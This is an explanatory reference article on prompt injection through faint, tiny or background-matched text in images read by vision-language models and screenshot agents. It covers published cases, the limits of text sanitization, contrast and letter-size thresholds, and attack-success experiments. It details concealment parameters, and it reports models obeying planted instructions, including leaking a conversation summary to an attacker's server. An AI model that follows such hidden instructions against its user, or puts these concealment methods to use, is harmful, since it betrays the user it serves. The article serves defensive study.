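# Faint and hidden text in images and screenshots read by AI assistants

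## Why cleaning text does not clean images

Hidden text in an image is writing so faint or small that a person looking at the picture normally is unlikely to notice it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds with text or actions, may still read the writing from the pixels and treat it as an instruction. Many AI applications clean the text they receive before passing it to a model, but this cleaning misses hidden text in an image because it arrives as pixels.

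The best-known early example dates from October 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could take images. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like an empty white square and asked what it said. The model replied that it didn't know, and that the cosmetics chain Sephora was having a 10% off sale. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) explains that Goodside had written instructions to answer this way on the square in off-white letters. Goodside's post, which DailyAI reproduced, called the picture "an unobtrusive image, for use as a web background". Daniel Feldman did something similar with a resume, and GPT-4V recommended hiring the candidate. According to The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image*, Feldman said that his version did not always work and depended on exactly where the words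 were on the page.

These replies prove that the attack was possible on one model in 2023, but they don't measure how often it works on any system in use today.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published less than three weeks before Goodside's post, warned that placing text in images makes text-based search methods infeasible and that the defense must rely on the visual system itself. The warning concerned jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its own rules, and OpenAI tested for them by turning known text jailbreaks into screenshots. The point about text-based methods also applies to Goodside's case, although there the user is the victim and cannot see the lettering.

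### What counts as hidden text

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in content the assistant reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) attribute this weakness to the way developers build these applications, which puts the developer's instructions and a stranger's data in one natural-language context without a reliable boundary between them. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes a scenario in which the instruction is in an image accompanying harmless text.

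Researchers measure such attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the planted instruction asks. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} I(q),$$

where $Q$ is the set of queries and $I(q)$ is 1 if the model followed the instruction on query $q$ and 0 if it did not. What counts as following differs from paper to paper. In one of their two benchmarks, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, count any executable call to the function the attacker wanted, whatever its arguments. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, a benchmark for AI screening of job applicants, also counts an attack as successful if the candidate's score rises by more than 10 points out of 100. Rates from two papers are therefore rarely comparable to the percentage point.

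Many image attacks use text that is plainly visible. Johann Rehberger drew a cartoon robot with speech bubbles instructing GPT-4V to summarize the conversation and put the summary into a web address on his server, and the model did so. NVIDIA describes instructions on T-shirts and signs. Anyone who looks at such a picture can read the words and may stop the attack, but a person will probably miss hidden text. The research literature often uses one term for both kinds, typographic prompt injection, which *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) defines as adversarial text rendered as an image and submitted to a vision-language model.

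A pixel noise attack uses an optimization program to compute small changes across the image that push the model toward a chosen output. The changes form no letters. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) compares an attack of this type with ATPI, a method that writes the instruction into the picture and tunes its color, size and position. ATPI altered the pictures less, scoring about 98 to 99 on a structural similarity scale where 100 means an unchanged image, while the noise attack scored about 71 to 73. As a defense, optical character recognition (OCR), which converts text in an image into characters, can in principle recover hidden text, but it doesn't help against noise because noise contains no text to recover.

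### Two routes into the model

Typed or extracted text reaches an application as a string of characters. The application can inspect, delete or replace any character before the tokenizer splits the string into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model then turns those tokens into vectors. Text is discrete until that step, so a zero-width space is either present or absent, and a one-line rule can find it.

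Images are processed differently from text. Software decodes the file into a grid of color values and usually resizes the grid to dimensions the model accepts. A vision encoder then divides the grid into patches and computes vectors from them. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrast as one between discrete tokens and patches of a rendered image. None of these steps has to produce any letters. According to NVIDIA, newer multimodal models pass visual tokens directly into the core reasoning layers without a separate image-to-text stage. A filter that needs a transcript, meaning the text that an OCR program or a model extracts from an image, would have to make its own.

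The path matters most for screenshot agents, assistants that operate a browser or computer by looking at images of the screen. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that faint text in a screenshot got past text-based sanitization in Perplexity's Comet browser. They could not tell whether Comet ran OCR first, because its code is not public. Some products may well run OCR and produce a transcript that a text filter can check, but the filter would find little to remove.

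### What text normalization removes

Text normalization is rule-based cleaning of text before a model or a memory store receives it. Some rules act on characters. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistant gateways, includes a function that works in five steps. It replaces control characters with a visible placeholder, deletes characters that override reading direction, deletes zero-width characters, adds a label to any line that imitates a speaker's turn to mark it as quoted content, and breaks up code fences so that quoted text cannot escape from its block. Other rules act on markup, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. Barach's pipeline reparses the document and keeps only what a browser would render. It also converts look-alike letters from other alphabets to Latin ones. *PhantomLint* (2025), a detector for hidden prompts in documents, lists the hiding methods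 that markup rules must handle: text in the background's color, text in elements with display switched off, text with zero opacity, text positioned far off the page, and text covered by an image.

The character rules address a real threat, because a sentence that looks normal to a person can contain invisible Unicode characters that the tokenizer still receives. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models on instructions written in such characters, over 8,308 graded outputs, and found that models from different providers tend to decode different invisible encodings.

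Each cleaning rule works almost only on the kind of hidden text it targets. Guo and Wei measured this on 6,200 pages in the style of social media. With no cleaning, models followed 34.0% of the instructions in hidden page elements and 23.2% of those in zero-width characters. Markup cleaning cut the rate for hidden elements to 12.3% but left zero-width characters at 23.0%. Unicode normalization cut the rate for zero-width characters to 7.8% but left hidden elements at 33.1%. For instructions in ARIA attributes, the labels that web pages provide for screen readers, the rate was only 9.6% without cleaning, and neither method changed it much.

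A raster image is a grid of color values, with no characters, elements or style attributes for these rules to match. OCR alone does not fix this, because normalization removes text based on how it was hidden rather than what it says, and OCR keeps the words but discards the color and size that hid them. In the transcript, a sentence written in off-white looks the same as the headline.

Defenders also lose an advantage when text is hidden in an image rather than in a document's code. Barach describes a "concealment dilemma" for attackers. In his benchmark of 104 synthetic documents, every planted instruction that escaped detection was one the attacker had left visible. Hiding text in code takes a hidden element or an odd character, which the filter finds, but hiding it in an image takes only a small difference between neighboring pixels, and shadows, paper textures and watermarks are full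 of those. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes hiding text from people from hiding it from filters. An attacker who works in HTML often needs a separate trick for each, whereas faint lettering in an image hides the text from both.

### One page, saved twice

Suppose a user asks an assistant to remember a hotel's web page so it can answer questions about the booking weeks later. Someone has planted the same instruction in four places on that page.

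If the assistant saves the page as text, a program fetches the HTML, and the markup sanitizer removes the elements it recognizes as hidden from that code. The program then extracts the remaining text, applies Unicode normalization, and puts the result in the memory store. The text reaches the tokenizer only later, when the assistant retrieves the relevant passage. Guo and Wei's test system also does its cleaning before anything enters the index.

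When an assistant saves a screenshot, a program captures the page as the browser displays it. Liu and colleagues note that page images already serve as units of retrieval, so the store may keep the image itself. Alternatively, a model may write a note about the image. Unicode normalization can run on that note, but it will not remove a planted instruction that the model has copied there, because the copy is made of ordinary characters.

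| Where the instruction sits | Page saved as text | Page saved as a screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible Unicode characters in a paragraph | Unicode normalization deletes them | The browser paints nothing, so the instruction is gone |
| Page element with display switched off | The markup sanitizer drops it | The browser paints nothing, so the instruction is gone |
| Page text in a color close to the background | The sanitizer drops it if its rules cover color; otherwise the store keeps it as ordinary text | The letters are in the pixels and no text filter runs |
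| Faint letters inside a photograph | Extraction skips the photograph and keeps at most its written description | The letters are in the pixels and no text filter runs |

For some carriers, a screenshot filters out hidden text better than the sanitizer does. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two other scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. About 70% of these were in places a browser never displays, such as HTTP headers, comments and metadata, so a screenshot would not contain them. But 2,397 relied on poor contrast between text and background. These can survive in a screenshot, but only if the two colors differ at least slightly. White letters on pure white leave no trace, which is why Goodside needed off-white.

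Images lack this filter, but overall they are not an easier way to attack a model than text. Zhang and colleagues found that models obey an instruction less often when it comes as a picture than as text, and they propose turning untrusted text into pictures as a defense. Their renderer prints all the text visibly, in black on white, and they state that the method does not protect against attacks that start out as images.

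### Four tests of equivalence

Whether an image defense can do for images what normalization does for text depends on what "the same" means. The four tests below were devised for this reference and are not a published standard.

1. Same input as the model: the defense works on exactly the data that the model will receive.
2. Decision by rule: a fixed procedure decides, and the same input always gets the same result.
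3. Legitimate content unharmed: ordinary material comes through readable and complete.
4. Resistance to an adaptive attack: the defense still works against somebody who knows how it works and designs the attack accordingly.

Even with text, it is hard to ensure that the safety filter checks the same input the model receives. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends keeping the tokenizers of the filter and the production model aligned, so that both treat invisible characters alike. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a failure in Java, which stores certain invisible characters as two halves. If an attacker nests one such pair inside another, a filter that passes over the string once deletes the inner pair, and the outer halves join into a new invisible character. Repeating the pass until nothing changes prevents this. Images have a similar problem,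 because a filter may check the uploaded file while the encoder receives a resized version with different pixels.

Text normalization is strongest when it applies fixed rules. Deleting a range of Unicode characters takes no judgment, and no wording in the text can stop the filter from doing it. A language model that looks for injections lacks this protection because, as Barach notes, it can itself follow the instructions it is supposed to detect.

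Cleaning text does slight damage to legitimate content. According to AWS, stripping the invisible tag characters turns the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. In Guo and Wei's tests, markup cleaning and Unicode normalization together lowered the share of answerable questions by roughly two percentage points. Cleaning images would probably do more damage, because disabled buttons, watermarks and fine print are faint or small for legitimate reasons.

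Text normalization works less well against adaptive attackers. Guo and Wei ran a second set of attacks, written by an adaptive red team, on 2,350 pages from real blogs, documentation and forums. The success rate rose from 12.0% to 15.8% under markup cleaning and from 19.1% to 22.2% under Unicode normalization. In Barach's benchmark, 16.7% of attacks still succeeded against the complete set of filters, which included a list of suspicious phrases, although the benchmark used a simulated screening program instead of a real language model.

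Text normalization also lets some attacks through, and the fair standard for image defenses is therefore what text cleaning achieves in practice. On Guo and Wei's figures, the right rule cuts the success of most hidden carriers by about two thirds, and markup cleaning, the slower of the two, adds about 3% to the running time. These figures probably understate how well the rules work, because about half of the pages in the corpus show their instruction openly, and a rule against hiding should not be expected to catch those. They also come from one benchmark, run on fairly small open models that were already old when the paper appeared. An image defense would roughly match what text already has if it removed two thirds of hidden-text attacks by a fixed rule, left pale buttons and fine print readable, and was only a few points less effective against an attacker who knew the rule.

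## How text is made hard for people to see

An attacker can hide text in an image from people by making the text faint, making it tiny, or matching it to the picture behind it. Faintness and size are easy to measure, and vision researchers tested both on human readers decades before vision-language models existed. How well text matches a photograph is harder to measure, and the attack papers described below tested this method on models but not on people.

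### Low contrast

Web designers measure faintness by the contrast ratio, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defines in its accessibility guidelines, known as WCAG. The calculation starts with relative luminance, the brightness of a color on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A screen color consists of red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and these values are not proportional to the light that the screen gives off. The formula in W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* therefore divides each value by 255 and converts the result, $v$, to a linear value:

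$$v_{\text{lin}} = \begin{cases} v/12.92 & \text{if } v \le 0.04045 \\ \left(\dfrac{v+0.055}{1.055}\right)^{2.4} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Relative luminance is a weighted sum of the three linear values, with green counting most:

$$L = 0.2126\,R + 0.7152\,G + 0.0722\,B$$

If $L_1$ is the luminance of the lighter color and $L_2$ that of the darker, the contrast ratio is

$$r = \frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}.$$

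The added 0.05 allows for light from the room that reflects off the screen. The ratio runs from 1:1 for identical colors to 21:1 for black on white.

WCAG requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1 for normal text and 3:1 for large text (at least 18 point, or 14 point bold). According to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, older display standards recommended 3:1 for people with normal vision. W3C multiplied this by 1.5 to compensate for the contrast sensitivity lost by people with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80. The 4.5:1 minimum therefore gives readers with weaker eyesight a comfortable margin, and text stays visible at much lower contrast.

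The off-white #FCFCFC has red, green and blue values of 252. Dividing 252 by 255 gives 0.988, which converts to a linear value of 0.973. On a white background, the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 1.023, or about 1.03:1.

Reading researchers mostly use another measure, Michelson contrast, which is the difference between the two luminances divided by their sum. If each luminance includes the 0.05 for reflected light, a contrast ratio $r$ converts to a Michelson contrast of $(r-1)/(r+1)$. The table gives both measures for four pairs of colors.

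| Text color | Background | Difference in levels | Contrast ratio | Michelson contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (252, 252, 252) | White | 3 | 1.03:1 | 1.3% |
| (235, 235, 235) | White | 20 | 1.19:1 | 9% |
| (57, 56, 59) | (37, 36, 39) | 20 | 1.33:1 | 14% |
| (118, 118, 118), the lightest gray that passes WCAG on white | White | 137 | 4.54:1 | 64% |

Two of these pairs differ by the same 20 levels, but the dark pair has clearly more contrast. Going down 20 levels from white cuts the luminance by about a sixth, whereas going up 20 levels from the dark gray more than doubles it. An attack described only by its pixel offset could therefore be much easier to see in one picture than in another. Contrast also depends on room lighting, so faint writing in a dark picture may be easy to see in a dark room but invisible in a bright office. Without any reflected light, the Michelson contrast of the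 dark pair would be about 38% instead of 14%, while the light pair's would stay at 9%.

People with normal vision can read text at a small fraction of full contrast. Legge, Rubin and Luebker (1987), in *Psychophysics of Reading-V. The Role of Contrast in Normal Vision*, had five people read aloud from lines of text that drifted across a monitor, and sped up the text until they began to make mistakes. With letters one degree wide, a little over twice the size of newsprint, the two readers whose results are shown in detail managed close to 300 words a minute at full contrast and nearly 200 at 10% contrast. They slowed to about 30 only when contrast fell to near 2%. Legge and Cheung (2004), in *Psychophysics of Reading*, a summary of two decades of this work, put the lowest contrast at which people can recognize a letter between 1% and 2%.

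By this standard, #FCFCFC text on white, with 1.3% contrast, is at the edge of what a person can make out. A person with normal vision could read text 20 levels below white at a good speed if the letters were large enough, even though its contrast ratio of 1.19:1 is far below anything WCAG allows.

A lot of hidden text is readable but goes unnoticed because nobody is looking for it. The reading experiments do not measure whether people notice text. Legge and colleagues put a single line of text on a screen in a dark room and told people to read it, whereas someone glancing at a web page has no reason to inspect a pale corner of a banner. The experiments show which text no one could read. The amount of text people would overlook is certainly larger, and it depends on what else is in the picture and what the person is doing.

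Legge and Cheung add that older people, people with cataracts and people using screens with glare often tolerate low contrast less well. Text in the same image can therefore be visible to one user and hidden from another.

### Differences in hue

The contrast ratio almost completely ignores hue. W3C designed it that way because many people cannot tell certain hues apart but still see differences in brightness. This is sensible for an accessibility rule, but it can give badly wrong results when the ratio is used to test for hidden text. Pure red letters on a medium gray of (127, 127, 127) have a contrast ratio of 1.00:1, yet anyone with normal color vision will see them at once.

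In *Psychophysics of reading. XI. Comparing color contrast and luminance contrast* (1990), Legge, Parish and colleagues measured how fast people read text that differed from its background in its mix of red and green. When the color difference was strong, the eight participants with normal vision read as fast as they did with strong luminance contrast. When text had both kinds of contrast, they read it only as fast as they would have with the more effective kind alone.

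Hue matters most when luminance contrast is weak, as it is in hidden text. *Arabic Reading Performance With a Chromatic Acuity Chart* summarizes an experiment by Knoblauch and colleagues in which added color made no difference once luminance contrast was above 12%, but helped people read fainter text. An attacker who wants to hide text therefore has to match the background's hue as well as its brightness. A filter that looks for low contrast ratios could wrongly flag text that users can see because its hue differs from the background's.

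### Faint text on ordinary websites

Low-contrast text is also common on pages that aren't part of any attack. The WebAIM Million is a yearly automated check of the home pages of a million popular websites. Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* says the latest check found text below the WCAG contrast minimum on 83.9% of home pages. The year before, WebAIM (2025) found it on 79.1% of home pages, with an average of 29.6 separate instances on each.

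WebAIM's software examines each page after scripts and styles have run. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) used only the colors declared in the raw HTML of 240 top domains, and found that about four in ten color pairings had too little contrast. The two methods would miss different things, but faint text was common in both sets of results.

A filter that removed everything below the WCAG minimum would therefore remove text from about five out of six home pages. A lower cutoff would remove less, but these surveys don't show how much less, because WebAIM counts text as failing whether its ratio is 4.4:1 or 1.1:1. Much of the failing text is probably gray text that most people read without trouble. To choose a cutoff, a designer would need to know how much legitimate text has a ratio near 1.2:1, which is about what an attacker would use for a hidden instruction.

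The surveys also leave out much of the faint text in screenshots. WCAG sets no minimum contrast for inactive buttons, logos, decoration, or words that are only part of what a photograph shows. It also exempts text that the designer meant to be invisible to everyone, so a page containing a hidden instruction can pass an accessibility audit.

Even where WCAG applies, the colors in a page's code can differ from those on the screen. Browsers smooth the edges of letters with intermediate shades, and W3C warns that thin fonts can appear much fainter than their declared color. A screenshot agent receives the smoothed pixels, so someone who checks contrast in the page's code may overestimate how visible the text is in the screenshot.

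### Small size

A person's ability to read small text depends on how large the letters appear to the eye, which researchers express as an angle determined by the letters' physical size and the viewing distance. Legge and Cheung report that, for high-contrast print, reading speed stays the same as letters shrink to about 0.25 degrees, roughly the size of newsprint held 40 cm away. Below this critical print size, people slow down sharply, and the smallest letters they can make out are typically a twelfth of a degree or somewhat less. The critical size varies with the font and the reader. *How to design font size for older adults*, a review of the research, gives a range of 0.15 to 0.3 degrees.

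On a standard monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 cm, a quarter of a degree covers about 10 pixels, and the limit of eyesight is about 3 pixels. These pixel counts differ on other devices. On a phone with 400 pixels per inch, held at 30 cm, a letter 10 pixels wide covers only about an eighth of a degree.

Text in an image file can appear at a very different size on the screen. If a web page displays a photograph 4,000 pixels wide in a space 800 pixels wide, the visitor sees any lettering at a fifth of its original width. A model that receives the original file may get more of the detail. Some attacks instead plant text that appears only after software has shrunk the image.

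A letter can only be so small, because it needs enough pixels to have a shape. Legge and Cheung calculate that tiny letters near the limit of eyesight each need a grid of at least about four by four samples, and that large letters need more, sometimes over 20 by 20.

Small size and low contrast hide text much better together than either does alone. In the 1987 experiment, Legge and colleagues also tested letters of 0.25 degrees. At full contrast, the same two people read these at close to 300 words a minute, as they had the one-degree letters. At 10% contrast, one reader's speed fell to about a quarter of that, and the other could not read the text at all. Text 20 levels below white may therefore be impossible to read at footnote size, even though it is fairly easy to read at headline size.

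A person may notice faint text without being able to read it. Legge and colleagues cite earlier work by Ginsburg, who found that people needed substantially more contrast to identify small letters than to detect them. At contrasts between those two levels, a planted sentence could look like a smudge or a compression artifact, and few people would zoom in to check.

### Blending into a background

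The contrast ratio compares two colors, but a photograph of gravel or leaves has no single background color. Its pixels vary in brightness, and letters are hard to see when they differ from the background by less than the background itself varies. A shift of 20 brightness levels that is visible on a smooth wall could be hard to see on gravel. The same variation may also hide the letters from the model, which has to read them for the attack to work.

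In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off on photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes. Their program used a segmentation model to divide each photograph into regions such as sky, water or pavement, then ranked them by size, evenness of texture and location. In the highest-ranked region, it wrote an instruction telling the target model to ignore the picture and output a fixed string. An attack counted as successful if the target model did so.

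The experiment targeted only GPT-4-turbo and ran each image five times in every configuration. GPT-4o's only role was to list the objects in each photograph. Some summaries wrongly say that the experiment tested several models.

GPT-4-turbo received only the image, with no question from a user, so the planted instruction was the only request in its input. This probably made the attack easier than it would be against an assistant already working on a task.

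Nagaraja and colleagues began with plainly visible, bright purple lettering. Twelve wordings succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. They then shrank the letters for eight of the best wordings. The average success rate was 38% at 30% of the starting size and 10% at 20%, and the attack never worked at 10% of the starting size. They don't convert these sizes into pixels or visual angles, so it is unclear whether a person could still have read the letters when the attack stopped working.

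Three ways of choosing the color of hidden lettering were compared. Each starts from the background color and makes it slightly lighter or darker by a fixed number of levels, called the brightness offset.

| Coloring method | Starting color | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per-character color | Average of the background behind each character | 19% in one region, 25% when spread over several |
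| Pixel blending | The original color of each pixel | 10% |
| One averaged color | Average of the whole region, the same for all characters | 41%, or 64% with a prefix naming the objects in the image |

The 41% is the fairest figure to compare with the other two methods, because the 64% also reflects the addition of a prefix telling the model to ignore the objects that GPT-4o had listed. Nagaraja and colleagues kept the color, position and offset the same, so at least some of the failures without the prefix probably occurred even though the model could read the text.

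The order of the three methods has a simple explanation. Let $\delta$ be the brightness offset and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the background around the average that the method uses. If the letters cover a typical sample of the background, the mean squared change to the pixels under them is

$$D = \delta^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Pixel blending shifts each pixel from its own original color, so $\sigma^2$ is zero and the photograph's texture continues through the letters. Per-character coloring flattens the texture behind each character, so $\sigma^2$ is the variance within that small patch. Using one color for the whole instruction makes $\sigma^2$ the variance of the entire region, which is normally larger. This single-color method worked best on the model, but it also changed the picture most at the same offset.

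This also explains why the attack still succeeded 18% of the time with a single averaged color and an offset of zero. The letters match the average color of the region behind them, but individual pixels in that region can be lighter or darker. If a pavement varies between levels 100 and 140 and the letters are all at 120, the letters are up to 20 levels too light in some places and up to 20 too dark in others, and they lack the grain of the stone around them. With zero offset, the letters would vanish if the surface were perfectly even or if the attack used pixel blending instead.

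The percentages are rough. In the letter-size test, each wording had 100 attempts at each size, which would mean only 20 photographs if each photograph was tried five times. Nagaraja and colleagues do not say how many photographs they used in the coloring tests. Some of the results look like noise. For instance, with per-character coloring in a single region, letters 5 levels lighter than the background never worked, while letters 5 levels darker worked 5% of the time.

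They also didn't test whether people could see the text, which is a bigger gap. They judged how well it was hidden by looking at the images themselves, and they mention mean squared error as a measure of distortion but give no values. Their abstract reports the 64% success rate as "under stealth constraints", but that means only that the researchers considered the text inconspicuous. Their descriptions suggest that it was not the best-hidden version, since they call the per-character lettering nearly imperceptible at normal scale and the single-color lettering a clean, low-contrast overlay.

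Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, got much better results with what is essentially pixel blending. His program looks for the most evenly colored part of a picture and shifts every pixel under the letters by a fixed amount. He tested it on 500 pictures of cats and dogs by asking Llava-Next-72B, an open model, to choose the breed from four options. The planted text named one of the wrong breeds. With a single copy of the text, the model gave that answer 26.6% of the time at a shift of 8 levels, 48.6% at 16 and 69.4% at 32. Repeating the text four times in the picture raised the rate at 32 levels to 76.6%.

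In this experiment the model did have a question to answer, so a competing task does not by itself stop such an attack. But the planted answer was one of the options given, so the attack did not have to make the model abandon its task. These rates are also the best from the five letter sizes Zhu tried. The two experiments differ in so many ways that the 10% Nagaraja and colleagues measured for pixel blending may reflect their model and photographs more than the method.

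Zhu describes the attack as covert enough to escape human detection but, again, reports no viewing test. Because he places the text on even surfaces, the contrast ratio gives a fair idea of how visible it was. A shift of 8 levels gives a ratio of about 1.07:1 on white and 1.11:1 on medium gray, or a Michelson contrast of 3% to 5%. People can recognize large letters at that level but read them slowly, and they could easily miss them in a picture of a dog. A shift of 32 levels, which produced Zhu's highest success rates, gives about 1.33:1 on white and 1.5:1 on medium gray, or a Michelson contrast of 14% to 20%. A person who looked at that part of the picture could read large letters there at close to normal speed.

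## What size and contrast models can read

A hidden instruction has no effect unless the model can read it. Legibility depends on how many pixels of each letter reach the model, which is often fewer than the image file contains, and on how much those pixels differ from the ones around them. Researchers have measured the effect of size directly by asking models to copy small text. Most of the evidence on contrast comes from attacks, which are a less direct test because an attack can fail even when the model has read every word.

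### From image to visual tokens

Each service that runs a vision-language model sets its own limits on image size. Anthropic's Claude models work on square patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch becomes one visual token, the counterpart of a token of text. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high needs

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{w}{28} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{h}{28} \right\rceil$$

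visual tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models take up to 4,784 visual tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side. Earlier models take 1,568 of each. If an image exceeds either limit, the service shrinks it to the largest size that meets both and keeps its proportions.

The token limit sets the final size of nearly all photos and screenshots. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under 1,568 pixels, but the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens, so an earlier Claude model receives it at 924 by 1,307 pixels.

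Screenshot agents are an exception because Anthropic's service rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools. The developer's own software has to shrink them, so what happens to faint or tiny letters depends on the resizing method the developer chose.

OpenAI's recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra receives almost any image at full size, but the service rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches. The "high" setting shrinks images to at most 2,500 patches. For the older GPT-4o, the service shrinks the image to fit a 2,048-by-2,048-pixel square, shrinks it again if the shorter side is still over 768 pixels, and covers the result with tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.

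Google limits the number of tokens per image but does not publish how many pixels each token covers. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, estimated this from how well Gemini 3.8 Flash read small text in large images. At the default setting, which allows 1,120 tokens, the model performed as if the service had shrunk large images to between 2,300 and 2,600 pixels on the longer side.

Once the vision encoder has computed its vectors, a component called a projector converts them into the form that the language model uses for words. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, write the sequence as

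$$K = P(E(\text{patchify}(I))),$$

where $I$ is the image, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the projector and $K$ the resulting visual tokens. One patch can contain a lot of small text. In an 8-pixel font, a 28-pixel square has room for about three lines and more than a dozen letters, all of which the model has to recover from a single token and its neighbors.

### A small letter in a large screenshot

Suppose a screenshot agent captures a 4K screen (3840 by 2160 pixels) containing a planted sentence with capital letters 12 pixels tall. The table shows how much of that height is left under the rules above.

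| Model and setting | Screenshot becomes | Capital letter becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3840 × 2160 (unchanged) | 12 px |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 8.1 px |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | about 2105 × 1184 | 6.6 px |
| Earlier Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 4.6 px |
| GPT-4o, default or high | 1365 × 768 | 4.3 px |

Resizing removes a larger share of a letter's area than of its height. A letter 12 pixels tall and 8 wide covers 96 pixels in the screenshot, about 43 after resizing to the newer Claude limit, and about 14 after resizing to the older one. The 14 pixels are slightly fewer than the 16 in the four-by-four grid that Legge and Cheung calculated as the minimum for tiny letters.

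Shrinking also makes thin letters fainter, because resizing software typically averages neighboring pixels. Under the older Claude limit, a stroke one pixel wide fills about 38% of a pixel in the smaller image. If the stroke was 20 levels darker than the background, it ends up about 8 levels darker. A faint sentence that an attacker tests on a small image may therefore disappear on a large screen. Most laptop screenshots are less affected, since the newer Claude models receive a 1920 by 1080 screenshot unchanged.

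### The smallest letters models can copy

Vohra and Xu measured how large text must be for models to read it. Each image showed a random five-character code in black on a small white label, with capitals from 4 to 128 pixels tall. They placed the labels on gray backgrounds of four sizes and asked seven models from four vendors to return the code exactly. A model's "readable size" is the letter height at which it got half the codes right.

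On the smallest background, 1024 by 768 pixels, every model had a readable size of 6 pixels or less, and for several it was close to 4 pixels, the smallest size tested. The readable size grew as the services shrank the images more. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was 4.2 pixels on the smallest background, 6.5 at 4096 by 3072, and 12.0 at 8000 by 6000. When the letters reached a model at less than half its readable size, no model read any of the codes correctly.

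For Claude, resizing explains most of this change. On the largest background, the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one, so if only resizing mattered, letters would have to be 1.74 times taller under the older limit. Vohra and Xu found ratios of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5. On the second-largest background, the ratio was only about 1.55 for both. Resizing also can't explain the result for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, whose readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across three backgrounds that its host does not shrink. A larger picture can therefore make small text harder to read for some other reason.

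The models did not have to search for these codes, which had a thick red ring around them, whereas nothing draws attention to a planted sentence. But a model can guess a half-legible word in a sentence from the words around it, which it cannot do with random characters.

Tang and Shin got similar results with 50 pages of computer-generated eye charts. Most of the models they tested read at least 90% of characters correctly down to a height of about 5 pixels. Older models needed taller characters to reach that accuracy, 6.3 pixels for GPT-5 and 7.2 for GPT-4o. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra read 27% of the characters correctly. In video frames of real packaging and books, with motion blur and odd angles, accuracy began to fall at around 20 pixels. Text that an attacker adds to a photograph with software has none of that blur, so its limit is probably closer to 5 pixels than to 20, unless the photograph's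 texture makes it harder to read.

Models are therefore no better than people at reading tiny, high-contrast text on an ordinary monitor, where a person at 60 cm can make out letters of about 3 pixels. But on a phone with 400 pixels per inch, held at 30 cm, the smallest letters a person can make out are about 7 pixels, so a model could read a sentence in 5- or 6-pixel letters that the phone's owner could not.

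An agent that zooms in can read even smaller text. Vohra and Xu also asked the models 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Sending each photograph in up to nine overlapping pieces, along with an overview, raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. The same technique would presumably reveal planted text that is too small to read in the full image.

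### Attack success by letter size

Two experiments measured how letter size affects an attack's success. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg printed 1,000 harmful requests from a public safety benchmark in black on white squares of 1024 by 1024 pixels, using twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. With each image, the researchers typed a request for the model to follow the instructions in it. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained anything useful for the harmful purpose. None of the text was hidden, and the attack was a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection because they asked the model to follow the image.

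| Font size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 px | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 px | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 px | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| 12 px | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| 20 px | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 px | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

Success rose steeply with font size up to 10 or 12 pixels and then leveled off. This agrees well with the eye charts. Capitals in a typical sans-serif font are about 0.7 times as tall as the font size, so a 6-pixel font has capitals of about 4 pixels, where most models begin to fail, and a 10-pixel font has capitals of about 7. GPT-4o was at a further disadvantage because OpenAI's default setting for it shrinks a 1024-pixel square image to 768 pixels, which turns a 6-pixel font into a 4.5-pixel one.

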